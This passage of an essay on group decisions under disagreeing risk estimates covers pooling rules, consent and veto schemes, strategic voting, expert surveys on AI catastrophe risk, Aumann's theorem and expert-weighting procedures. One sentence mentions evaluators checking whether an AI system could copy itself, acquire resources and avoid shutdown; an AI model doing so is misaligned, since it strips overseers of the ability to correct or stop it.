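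It is still an open question whether a weaker Pareto principle would let such a group count everyone. The common-taste condition that Danan and colleagues used for plain ranges doesn't carry over easily, because allowances are amounts of utility. Doubling a person's utilities also doubles their allowances, so the group can't combine people's beliefs until it settles the scale of their tastes.

Kurata and Nakamura's mirror principle, discussed earlier, causes trouble for similar groups when it ties their silence to their members' silence. Even without that principle, a group that withholds judgement reaches no verdict on the cases its members dispute most. The stakeholders would still have to decide whether to use the system, and a rule for what happens when the group is silent would in practice determine the outcome.

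### Mixing two standards

Ceron and Vergopoulos want a complete ranking that fully follows neither unanimity nor statewise dominance. They start from a requirement weaker than either: the group must rank f at least as high as g if every member does and the group itself ranks f's outcome at least as high as g's in every state. This requires the group neither to build the plant nor to refuse it, because both districts want the plant but the group considers its outcome worse in both states.

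They assume that the members maximise expected utility and that the group's ranking is complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. Mixing two acts with the same third act mustn't change how the group ranks them. There are also technical conditions, for example that any finite set of lotteries lies between two lotteries which everyone agrees are better and worse. The group's value for an act must then be

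V(f) = γ × (w₁EU₁(f) + … + wₙEUₙ(f)) + (1 − γ) × EU₀(f)

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 and the welfare weights add up to 1. The first part is the ex ante welfare rule. In the second part, EU₀ uses a probability and a utility function that belong to the group. If γ is above zero, that utility function must be the same weighted sum of the members' utilities. The group's probability needn't have anything to do with the members', so it could come from a survey.

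At equal weights, the plant is worth 0.5 by the districts' own expectations and −4 by the group's. The group builds it if 0.5γ − 4(1 − γ) is positive, so γ must be above 8/9, or about 0.89. For the duel between men who are each 85 percent sure of winning, the values are 0.10 and −2, so γ must be above 20/21, or about 0.95.

Ceron and Vergopoulos compare the duel with a case where they find unanimity more appealing. A father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever child does better in a test. Each child's welfare equals the number of years they receive. Both children put their own chance of winning at one third, so each expects 8/3 (about 2.7) years from the test and prefers the guaranteed three. But the test provides eight years in total, whoever wins, compared with six under the equal plan. If γ is above 3/4, the group follows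 the children's preference. A group with γ between 3/4 and 20/21 can therefore forbid the duel and still pay for three years each.

The children's agreement may not be what makes the equal plan attractive. Their chances can't both be one third if one of them has to win, so they agree only because at least one of them is too pessimistic. A father who cares about equality might prefer three years each to eight and none even if he knew who would win. Under the square-root formula from Fleurbaey's approach, eight years for one child and none for the other are only as good as two years each, so three years each is better whatever the children expect.

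Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that when people's tastes are diverse, the mixed rule satisfies the full Pareto principle only if γ is 1 or everyone who counts shares the group's probabilities. It satisfies statewise dominance only if γ is 0 or everyone who counts has the same probabilities. If γ is between 0 and 1 and the people who count disagree on probabilities, the group will therefore violate both principles in some cases. With γ at 0.9, for instance, the group builds the plant, which makes things worse in every state, and forbids the duel, which both men want.

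Those two decisions look odd together because, if utilities are comparable across the examples, the plant lowers the districts' total utility by 8 and the duel lowers the men's by only 4. The group accepts the plant and rejects the duel because the districts are more confident than the duellists. If each man were 95 percent sure of winning, each would expect a utility of 0.70 from the duel, and the group would value it at 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.43 and allow it. The mixed rule can still approve a harmful act when people are overconfident in opposite directions, though they must be more overconfident than under the pure ex ante rule.

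The rule can also overrule agreement that isn't spurious. For example, two stakeholders with the same stakes might put the system's probability of failure at 0.01 and 0.05. Both want to use it, and on average they value using it at 0.67. If the group's own estimate is 0.15, the group values using it at −0.65 and rejects it whenever γ is below about 0.49.

Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest reading γ as a measure of how paternalistic the group is, with lower values meaning more paternalism. Their theorem shows that γ exists, but the group chooses its value. A group that chooses a value between 0 and 1 can't promise either to follow its members whenever they agree or to refuse whatever it would regret in every state.

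## What if everyone must approve before a risk is taken?

Members who don't want others to overrule them may prefer a consent rule to any of these compromises, because it gives each of them a veto. The group doesn't have to agree on a pooled probability or welfare weights, since each member only has to say whether the risk is worth taking by their own estimate.

In the shared-harm case, stakeholder 2 vetoes the system, so it isn't used. When everyone has the same stakes, the decision depends only on the highest estimate. If 99 people put the probability of failure at 0.01 and one person put it at 0.10, that person would veto the system because 0.10 is above the break-even probability. Adding people can't lower the highest estimate, so a larger group is at least as likely to refuse.

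When stakes differ, the person who refuses needn't be the most pessimistic. Suppose a neighbour would gain 1 if the system worked and lose 100 if it failed. The neighbour would refuse even at stakeholder 1's estimate of a 1% chance of failure, because the expected payoff would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A consent rule is cautious only when the option that needs no approval is the safe one. Suppose the system is already running, and the group needs everyone's approval to switch it off. Stakeholder 1 expects 0.89 from keeping it and refuses, so the lowest estimate of the probability of harm determines the outcome.

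### Refusals by mistake

A sound proposal can fail when many people must all approve it. Suppose each of 20 people has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting such a proposal, and their mistakes are independent. All 20 approve with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one person blocks the proposal about 64 percent of the time. To bring that down to 5 percent, each person would have to err only about once in 400 cases. The group blocks sound proposals less often if its members tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 relied on one report that wrongly rejected sound proposals 5 percent of the time, they would block them only 5 percent of the time.

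Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study the opposite arrangement, in which any one person can act without the others. In one of their examples, 20 nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. If the project is in fact harmful, and each of N people independently has a probability p of thinking it beneficial, the probability that somebody acts is

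1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 0.16, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is already about 50 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone wants what is best for all and nobody's judgement is biased.

A veto creates the reverse problem, because one person's mistake can block a good project. If four people could each veto a project worth +1, somebody would do so about half the time. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good. In the shared-harm case, stakeholder 2 decides under a consent rule, but stakeholder 1 would decide if either could switch the system on alone.

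One remedy is to allow for the curse before acting. Suppose projects' true values also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if two people can each act alone, they should do so only when they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. By symmetry, four people who each hold a veto should use it only when they estimate the value at below −1. In the five-person version of the model, a simple majority vote does almost as well as a group that knows the project's true value.

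This advice assumes that the others' judgements are as good as one's own and that one hasn't yet taken them into account. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises people who describe the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. Stakeholder 2 may have already considered the estimate of 0.01 and still believe the probability is 0.20, in which case the curse gives stakeholder 2 no further reason to hold back. A lone objector may also have noticed something that everyone else missed.

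### How many approvals?

A group could require fewer approvals. If two objections were needed to block a proposal, the 20 people in the example would wrongly block it 26 percent of the time, and if three were needed, about 8 percent of the time. But one or two people could then suffer a loss from a proposal they had voted against.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by distinguishing two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person expects to lose from decisions that others make against that person's wishes. They fall as the required number of approvals rises, reaching zero when everyone must approve. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required number of approvals, and steeply near unanimity, because each holdout can bargain for a better deal. The best rule minimises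 the sum of the two, so it can vary with the kind of decision. A group might require unanimity when a mistake could ruin someone and a majority otherwise.

Unanimity reduces external costs to zero only in the sense that nobody accepts a deal that looks bad by their own estimate at the time. South approves the plant but still ends up at −9 if the leak spreads south. This weakens Buchanan and Tullock's argument for unanimity when people disagree about the odds.

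### When voters think about each other

People may also vote differently because they know that approval must be unanimous. A jury that must be unanimous to convict resembles a group that must be unanimous to take a risk. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue that requiring unanimity can make wrongful convictions more likely. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that in this case the others must have seen strong evidence, and so vote to convict.

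Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and three people each privately run a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. They all want to use the system if it is more likely to be safe than not, and using it requires all three votes. If the other two vote according to their own tests, someone whose test gave a bad result can reason that their vote matters only if both of the other results were good. Each good result multiplies the odds of safety by four and each bad result divides them by four, so with two good results and one bad one, the odds are 4 to 1 that the system is safe, and this person should approve.

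But if everyone always approved, approval would give no information about the test results. When all three people follow the same strategy, the stable outcome is that each person with a bad result approves two times in seven, or about 29 percent of the time. With 20 people, each person with a bad result approves about 89 percent of the time.

| | Unsafe system goes ahead | Safe system stays unused |
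|---|---|---|
| 3 people, all must approve, honest votes | 0.8% | 49% |
| 3 people, all must approve, strategic votes | 8% | 37% |
| 20 people, all must approve, honest votes | almost never | 99% |
| 20 people, all must approve, strategic votes | 15% | 37% |
| 20 people, majority, honest votes | 0.06% | 0.3% |

When people vote strategically, adding voters makes an unsafe system more likely to go ahead. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find the same for juries. Under a unanimity rule, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals can both be common, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

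Real voters partly behave as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people in a comparable situation, some under a majority rule and some under a unanimity rule. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Individual votes matched the theory better than group decisions did.

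*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies that jurors can talk to each other and that a divided jury may lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. A 1997 version of the paper identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is stable if either feature is present. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. The reply seems persuasive for a committee that discusses its evidence and can send a proposal back for more tests, but less so for 20 separate offices that each return a signed form.

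### Buying consent with a bet

Stakeholder 1 wants the system and needs stakeholder 2's approval, so the two have a reason to bargain. Suppose utility is transferable, meaning that one person can give up a unit and the other gains a unit. Stakeholder 1 offers to pay stakeholder 2 an indemnity of 7 if the system fails. A failure then costs stakeholder 1 a total of 17 and stakeholder 2 only 3:

Stakeholder 1: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−17) = 0.82

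Stakeholder 2: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−3) = 0.20

Both stakeholders now approve. The promise costs stakeholder 1 only 0.07 in expectation, but stakeholder 2 values it at 1.40. Both would also approve with any indemnity between 6 and 89, so stakeholder 2 could hold out for much more.

But the payment only moves part of the loss from one stakeholder to the other, so their combined loss from a failure is still 20. At the linear pool's probability of 0.105, their combined expected utility is 0.895 × 2 + 0.105 × (−20) = −0.31, the same as without the indemnity. A group using the linear pool would still refuse the system, and a group using the geometric pool would have accepted it even without the indemnity.

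The no-betting test accepts the deal. If both stakeholders put the probability of failure at p, the deal would be worth 1 − 18p to stakeholder 1 and 1 − 4p to stakeholder 2, so both would gain at any p below 1/18, or about 0.056. The stricter test, approval under each person's belief, rejects it:

| | Value to stakeholder 1 | Value to stakeholder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If failure has probability 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
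| If failure has probability 0.20 | −2.60 | 0.20 |

Stakeholder 2 expects the deal to be a disaster for stakeholder 1, and can approve it only by ignoring that harm.

The stricter test seems right here. If the stakeholders shared an estimate of p, an indemnity could never change the group's decision. Both can gain from a deal only if their combined expected gain, 2 − 22p, is positive. That requires p to be below 1/11, and both would then approve the system without any payment. They therefore need the indemnity to reach agreement only because their estimates differ, which makes it a bet on the failure.

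An indemnity still has some use, because it shows that stakeholder 1 is sincere. Someone who privately put the probability of failure above 1/18 would expect to lose by offering to pay 7. Stakeholder 2 might reasonably lower their estimate of 0.20 after seeing the offer. But stakeholder 1 could be sincere and still wrong, and the promise is worth little if a failure would leave stakeholder 1 unable to pay or would cause harm that no payment can repair.

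Both districts already want the plant, so they don't need to bargain. A consent rule therefore blocks a system that might be worth using and allows a plant that is harmful on any estimate if everyone's welfare counts equally. Consent may matter morally, but it doesn't show that the group's estimates are sound.

### Looking for a mixture that everyone accepts

Sometimes no single option satisfies everyone, but a random mixture of options does. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find such a mixture. Its motivating example is an AI system that a developer may release only after several reviewers, such as a safety team and a compliance team, each approve it. The developer could, for example, send 90 percent of requests to a capable but riskier model and 10 percent to a more robust one.

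In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and a personal minimum. The person accepts a mixture if its expected utility reaches that minimum. They give this example:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

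Each option has at least one person who rejects it. But all three people accept choosing among the options at random, with probability 0.25 for option 1, 0.60 for option 2 and 0.15 for option 3.

The organiser doesn't know anyone's utilities or minimum, and can only propose mixtures and get a yes or no. To find out what one person will accept, the organiser first asks about each option alone, then about mixtures of an option the person rejects and one the person accepts. As the share of the accepted option grows, the answer switches from no to yes exactly once, and each further question can halve the range that contains the switching point. With m options, m − 1 of these switching points determine every mixture the person would accept.

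It would be slow to do this for everyone. Instead, the organiser proposes a mixture that meets all the requirements found so far and asks the remaining people about it. Only when someone says no does the organiser work out that person's full requirements and try again. With n people, the number of questions grows at worst in proportion to

n² + n × m × log(1/ε)

where ε is the smallest step in which utilities and minimums can vary. A version that picks people at random needs the full requirements of only a small fraction of them, on average, when people greatly outnumber options. Choo and colleagues also prove that any method that is always right needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

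If no mixture is acceptable to everyone, the method also detects this. With m options, the requirements of at most m people are enough to prove it. For example, with three options and 1,000 stakeholders, the organiser could point to three or fewer people whose demands conflict. It would then make sense to change the options, perhaps by adding a safeguard, because further searching would not help.

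In the shared-harm case, any chance of using the system leaves stakeholder 2 worse off than having no system, so stakeholder 2 would reject any mixture of the two. Suppose the developer adds a limited version worth 0.3 to each stakeholder for certain. Stakeholder 2 would then accept a mixture of the full and limited versions that used the full system up to 20 percent of the time, since 0.2 × (−1.2) + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0. But stakeholder 2 would prefer the limited version alone, and so would a group using the linear pool. The method is designed to find an option everyone can accept, which may not be the best one.

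It also depends on accurate and honest answers. Choo and colleagues leave noisy judgements for later work and set strategic answers aside. If 20 people each wrongly rejected an acceptable mixture 5 percent of the time, a final check with all of them would fail 64 percent of the time. The assumption that utilities come in steps also matters. If they could take any value, there might be only one acceptable mixture, and no finite number of yes-or-no questions could guarantee finding it.

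### A veto in proportion to numbers

Another approach keeps the veto but makes its strength depend on how many people share an objection. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a group with a given share of the voters should be able to rule out the same share of the options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to collective consent. Each voter gives a utility for every option and says which ones are acceptable. The method produces a list of options that society permits, which may include all of them or none.

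Dong and colleagues give three reasons for blocking an option: too few people approve it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For the second reason, they define a "disapproval veto core". A group S of the n voters can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − |S|/n of the options to it, where |S| is the number of voters in S.

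With 20 voters and ten options, five people who agree can block the two options they like least. To block an option, they must all prefer more than 75 percent of the options to it, which means at least eight of the ten. One person would have to prefer more than 95 percent, which is impossible with only ten options, so a single mistaken objection can't block anything.

Proportional vetoes don't ensure that many people approve of the options that remain. An option can survive because its opponents dislike it for different reasons and prefer different alternatives. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose an "approval-weighted" version, which divides the size of the objecting group by the number of people who approve the option instead of by the number of voters. If s of n voters disapprove and the rest approve, the objectors' share of the veto rises from s/n to s/(n − s). This is a small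 change for small groups, but it gives half the voters a full veto.

Suppose 20 people must either use a system or not, and everyone who rejects it would rather have no system. Under the original version, it takes 11 objectors to block the system. Under the approval-weighted version, it takes seven, because 7/13 is more than one half while 6/14 is less. If each person wrongly objected 5 percent of the time, the approval-weighted version would block a sound system about once in 30,000 cases, compared with 64 percent of the time under the consent rule. But six people with well-founded objections could not stop an unsafe one.

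Dong and colleagues tried several rules on five datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Cases with an option that everyone approves | Majority approval permits an option that a minority could veto | Original veto core permits an option with under half approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical questions | 319 | 175 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated elections | 600 | 0 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
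| Kidney allocation | 60 | 0 | 37 | 60 |
| Dilemmas for self-driving cars | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A consent rule would have permitted nothing in the simulated elections, the political elections and the kidney cases. The original veto core was often too permissive. In the median political election, only 4 percent of voters approved the least popular option it permitted. The approval-weighted version avoided both errors in every dataset, as the theory guarantees.

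The experiments are less realistic than they may appear. In the kidney data, 301 people said how much eight features of a patient should matter, and Dong and colleagues assumed that each person approved any simulated patient whose score on those features was positive. In the self-driving data, the voters are 137 countries, and a statistical model determines which randomly generated policies each country approves. Only the data on political elections and AI answers use people's own approvals. For the AI answers, Dong and colleagues dropped every question on which nobody objected to any answer.

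Their third reason for blocking an option can also bring the consent rule back. If everyone approves of at least one option, any option without unanimous approval is blocked. In the shared-harm case, both stakeholders could reasonably call having no system acceptable. The group would then have to refuse the system even if only stakeholder 2 objected to it. The decision can therefore depend heavily on whether "do nothing" is on the list, and whether people regard it as acceptable or merely as what they have now.

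The other options on the list also matter, because a group can veto only a share of the total. Suppose a firm proposes nine slightly different plants alongside "no plant", and five of 20 residents oppose all nine. Under the original version, those five can block only two of the plants. Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully, but even then, whoever writes the list could manipulate the result.

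Neither of the 2026 models would stop the two-district plant. Both start from people's utilities for whole options, which already include their beliefs about what each option will do. North and South would each report that the plant is acceptable, and neither model would require them to report where they think the leak will go.

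## How far apart are real estimates of harm, and what narrows them?

The stakeholders in the shared-harm case put the probability of failure at 0.01 and 0.20, a factor of 20 apart. Real disagreements can be much wider. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group put the probability at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

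Much of the recent survey evidence is about AI, where there are few past cases to help settle disagreements. How large the disagreement looks depends a good deal on what researchers ask and how they summarise the answers.

### What 272 experts expected

In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions several times without meeting. Between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

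For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. These are the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that nobody takes new precautions:

| Risk | Experts | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Approximate standard deviation |
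|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

The intervals show how precisely the sample determines the panel's mean, not how far apart the experts' answers are. The last column gives a rough estimate of that spread, which is half the interval's width divided by 1.96 and multiplied by the square root of the number of experts. In every row the spread is larger than the mean. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low probabilities while a minority gave very high ones.

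Saeri and colleagues also asked how the estimates would change if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. The mean estimate fell to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and 7 percent for competition. But they deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have had quite different ones in mind.

The panel agreed more about who is exposed to these risks and who should deal with them. Experts rated each type of actor, such as AI users or developers, from 1 to 5. The main criterion for consensus was that at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median. The panel reached consensus in 81 percent of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent where it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, because it hides any disagreement among experts who would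 have gone above the top score.

Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most disagreements about exposure, but not those about responsibility, which depend on values. Some experts also disagreed about what the questions meant. One discussed a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants. Two experts who expected the same number of resulting deaths could give different ratings if one counted all of them and the other counted only those that the likely alternative would have prevented.

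The published results give the panel's final answers but don't compare the spread of answers in the first and last rounds, so we can't tell from them whether exchanging reasons brought the experts closer together. The later questionnaires also came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

### How much the question matters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its newest results on catastrophe, from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

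Another question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the median for 2030 is 1 percent, while the Delphi panel's mean for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5 percent. Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The threshold for the first estimate is 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic.

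The institute's question about smaller events allows a closer comparison because it had the same financial threshold. Experts gave such an event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, assuming it happened by 2050. Multiplying this by 62 percent gives roughly 15 percent by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi figures, though multiplying medians is only an approximation.

The group's estimate also depends on which average it uses. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 5 and 60 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 13.8 percent. Linear pooling with equal weights gives the mean, so the person who answered 60 percent has a large influence.

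The institute's summary does not report how far apart the forecasters were. An earlier account of the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts and attributes about half the total variance in their forecasts to disagreement between them. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty and would remain even if they all had the same central forecast.

Small changes in wording can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched its forecasting panel, reported the answers to one question as direct forecasts of AI progress. The question had asked forecasters how the panel would later judge that progress, and the institute corrected the post after readers noticed the difference. A forecaster who expects the other panellists to judge badly would answer the two questions differently.

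### Two attempts at persuasion

From June to October 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated long-term risks and tried to persuade each other. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent. The two groups' estimates hardly converged during the tournament, although participants were rewarded for good arguments.

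In the smaller study of 2023, worried and sceptical participants looked together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group changed its estimate much during the study, which appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

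The two groups' estimates were closer for the distant future. When asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, the sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the worried group gave a median of 40 percent. So they disagreed partly about how soon AI could do such damage. That still matters to a group deciding whether to accept a risk now.

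The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated some advances in AI. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent probability to this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

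This record gives little reason to prefer one group's long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions about 2030 to find out whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different views on existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). But skill at predicting test scores or disease outbreaks may not carry over to events that have never happened.

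### Aumann's agreement theorem

Intelligent people can discuss a question for months and still disagree by a factor of ten or more. In 1976, however, Aumann proved that two people's estimates of an event's probability must be equal if they started with the same probabilities, used Bayes's rule to update on what each learned privately, and have common knowledge of their new estimates. Common knowledge means that both people know both estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

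The proof is short. Let E be the event, p the probabilities they started with, and q₁ and q₂ their new estimates. Let M be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge between them to contain the true one. The different things that person 1 might have learned divide M into separate parts. Person 1's estimate must be q₁ in every part, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of E given M is a weighted average of the estimates in those parts, so

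p(E | M) = q₁

The same argument for person 2 gives p(E | M) = q₂. Since both started with the same p, the two estimates are equal.

If the theorem's conditions held in the shared-harm case, the stakeholders could not keep their estimates at 0.01 and 0.20 once those estimates were common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to most practical disagreements. They find the assumption of identical starting probabilities especially problematic and note that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

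The experts in the Delphi study clearly lacked common knowledge of one another's estimates. They saw charts of earlier answers, but not who had given them or how those people would answer now. Even in the 2022 tournament, participants did not fully know one another's views. The people most worried about AI thought other participants' long-term forecasts were higher than they were.

The 22 participants in the later study had weeks to learn what the other side thought, so their disagreement is more likely to have come from different starting probabilities than from not knowing each other's views. People who treat AI as another new technology start with a much lower probability of extinction than people who compare it to the arrival of a more capable species. The theorem also assumes that people know that the others are rational, and participants on opposite sides may well have doubted this.

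People can agree while leaving private information unused, as in the horse race described earlier, and exchanging estimates doesn't always reveal it. If two fair coins are tossed and two people each see a different one, both put the probability that the coins match at one half, whatever they see. They learn nothing new by sharing that estimate, but if they said what they saw, both would know whether the coins match.

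### Keeping the range of defensible views

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how often an earthquake might shake the site harder than a given amount. Experts interpret the limited evidence differently, and regulators can't wait for them to agree. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) proposed a procedure for such cases, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated in 2018.

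The procedure doesn't aim at consensus. It aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range gives its limits. There are four levels of study, and a Level 3 study, the type that US nuclear plants used to reassess their sites after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, works roughly like this:

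1. The sponsor appoints a technical team, which is responsible for the result, and an independent panel of reviewers, who follow the project from beginning to end.
2. The team collects all potentially relevant data, models and methods. Outside specialists help it find them at a first workshop.
3. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them against technical challenges.
4. The team combines the defensible models in a "logic tree", whose branches represent alternative models or values, each with a weight. It keeps the randomness of earthquakes separate from uncertainty about which model is right.
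5. At a third workshop, the team sees how much each choice affects the calculated hazard, and the reviewers question its preliminary models.
6. The team revises its models, calculates the final hazard and documents its reasons for including, weighting or excluding each model. The reviewers then write a closing letter on whether the team followed the procedure and captured the range.

In the shared-harm case, such a team might find two defensible models, one giving a failure probability of 0.01 and the other 0.20. If it weighted them 0.6 and 0.4, the mean would be 0.086, just below the break-even probability of 0.091. The mean alone would favour using the system, but the full result would also show that the team gave 40 percent weight to a model under which the system should not be used.

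The weights depend on the evidence for each model, not on how many people support it or how much they have at stake. The team would have to remove any model it considered indefensible. The commission's guidance warns against keeping such models at a low weight just to include everyone's ideas.

The procedure also includes steps to keep experts from becoming attached to early answers. Early calculations show hazard only relative to a baseline, so experts can see which choices matter without steering towards a familiar or convenient level of shaking. The guidance advises against writing up preliminary models in detail, because people may then be reluctant to change them.

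The main weakness is that no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the right range, so confidence in the result depends on the procedure and the reviewers. The guidance acknowledges that experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, and reviewers who share the team's assumptions may not notice.

### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in a 1991 book, does include a test. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer perhaps ten or twenty questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that, by the expert's estimate, the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.

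An expert is well calibrated if the true answers fall into the intervals about that often. Suppose there are 20 test questions:

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal expert | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

To calculate the score, let sⱼ be the share of true answers in interval j, pⱼ the interval's probability and N the number of questions. The analyst computes

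2N × Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

and uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to get a result at least this large by chance. That probability is the calibration score. Expert B was badly overconfident, since half the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90 percent of them.

An expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst also gives each expert an information score, which measures how concentrated their distributions are compared with a flat distribution over a range of plausible answers. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if B's information score were three times A's, A would have over 600 times as much weight as B. In the usual version, the analyst chooses the cutoff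 that gives the combined forecast the best score, then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that had used the method. Performance weights beat equal weights on the test questions in 32 of them, but the comparison favours performance weights because the same questions were used to set them. Robert Clemen had raised this objection in 2008. When he left out one question at a time and set the weights using the others, performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that leaving out a question an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in the combined forecast for that question.

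Colson and Cooke weighted experts by their performance on 80 percent of the questions and tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and informativeness. The gain came from narrower distributions, while calibration was somewhat worse. That is a drawback for a group worried about rare harms, which may care more about missing an extreme outcome than about having a precise forecast.

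The method also needs test questions that resemble the ones the experts will be asked to judge. An analyst can test engineers on the failure rates of similar systems, but has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to write questions. With only ten questions, luck can greatly affect the scores, and one or two experts may end up with nearly all the weight.

### Does discussion make estimates more accurate?

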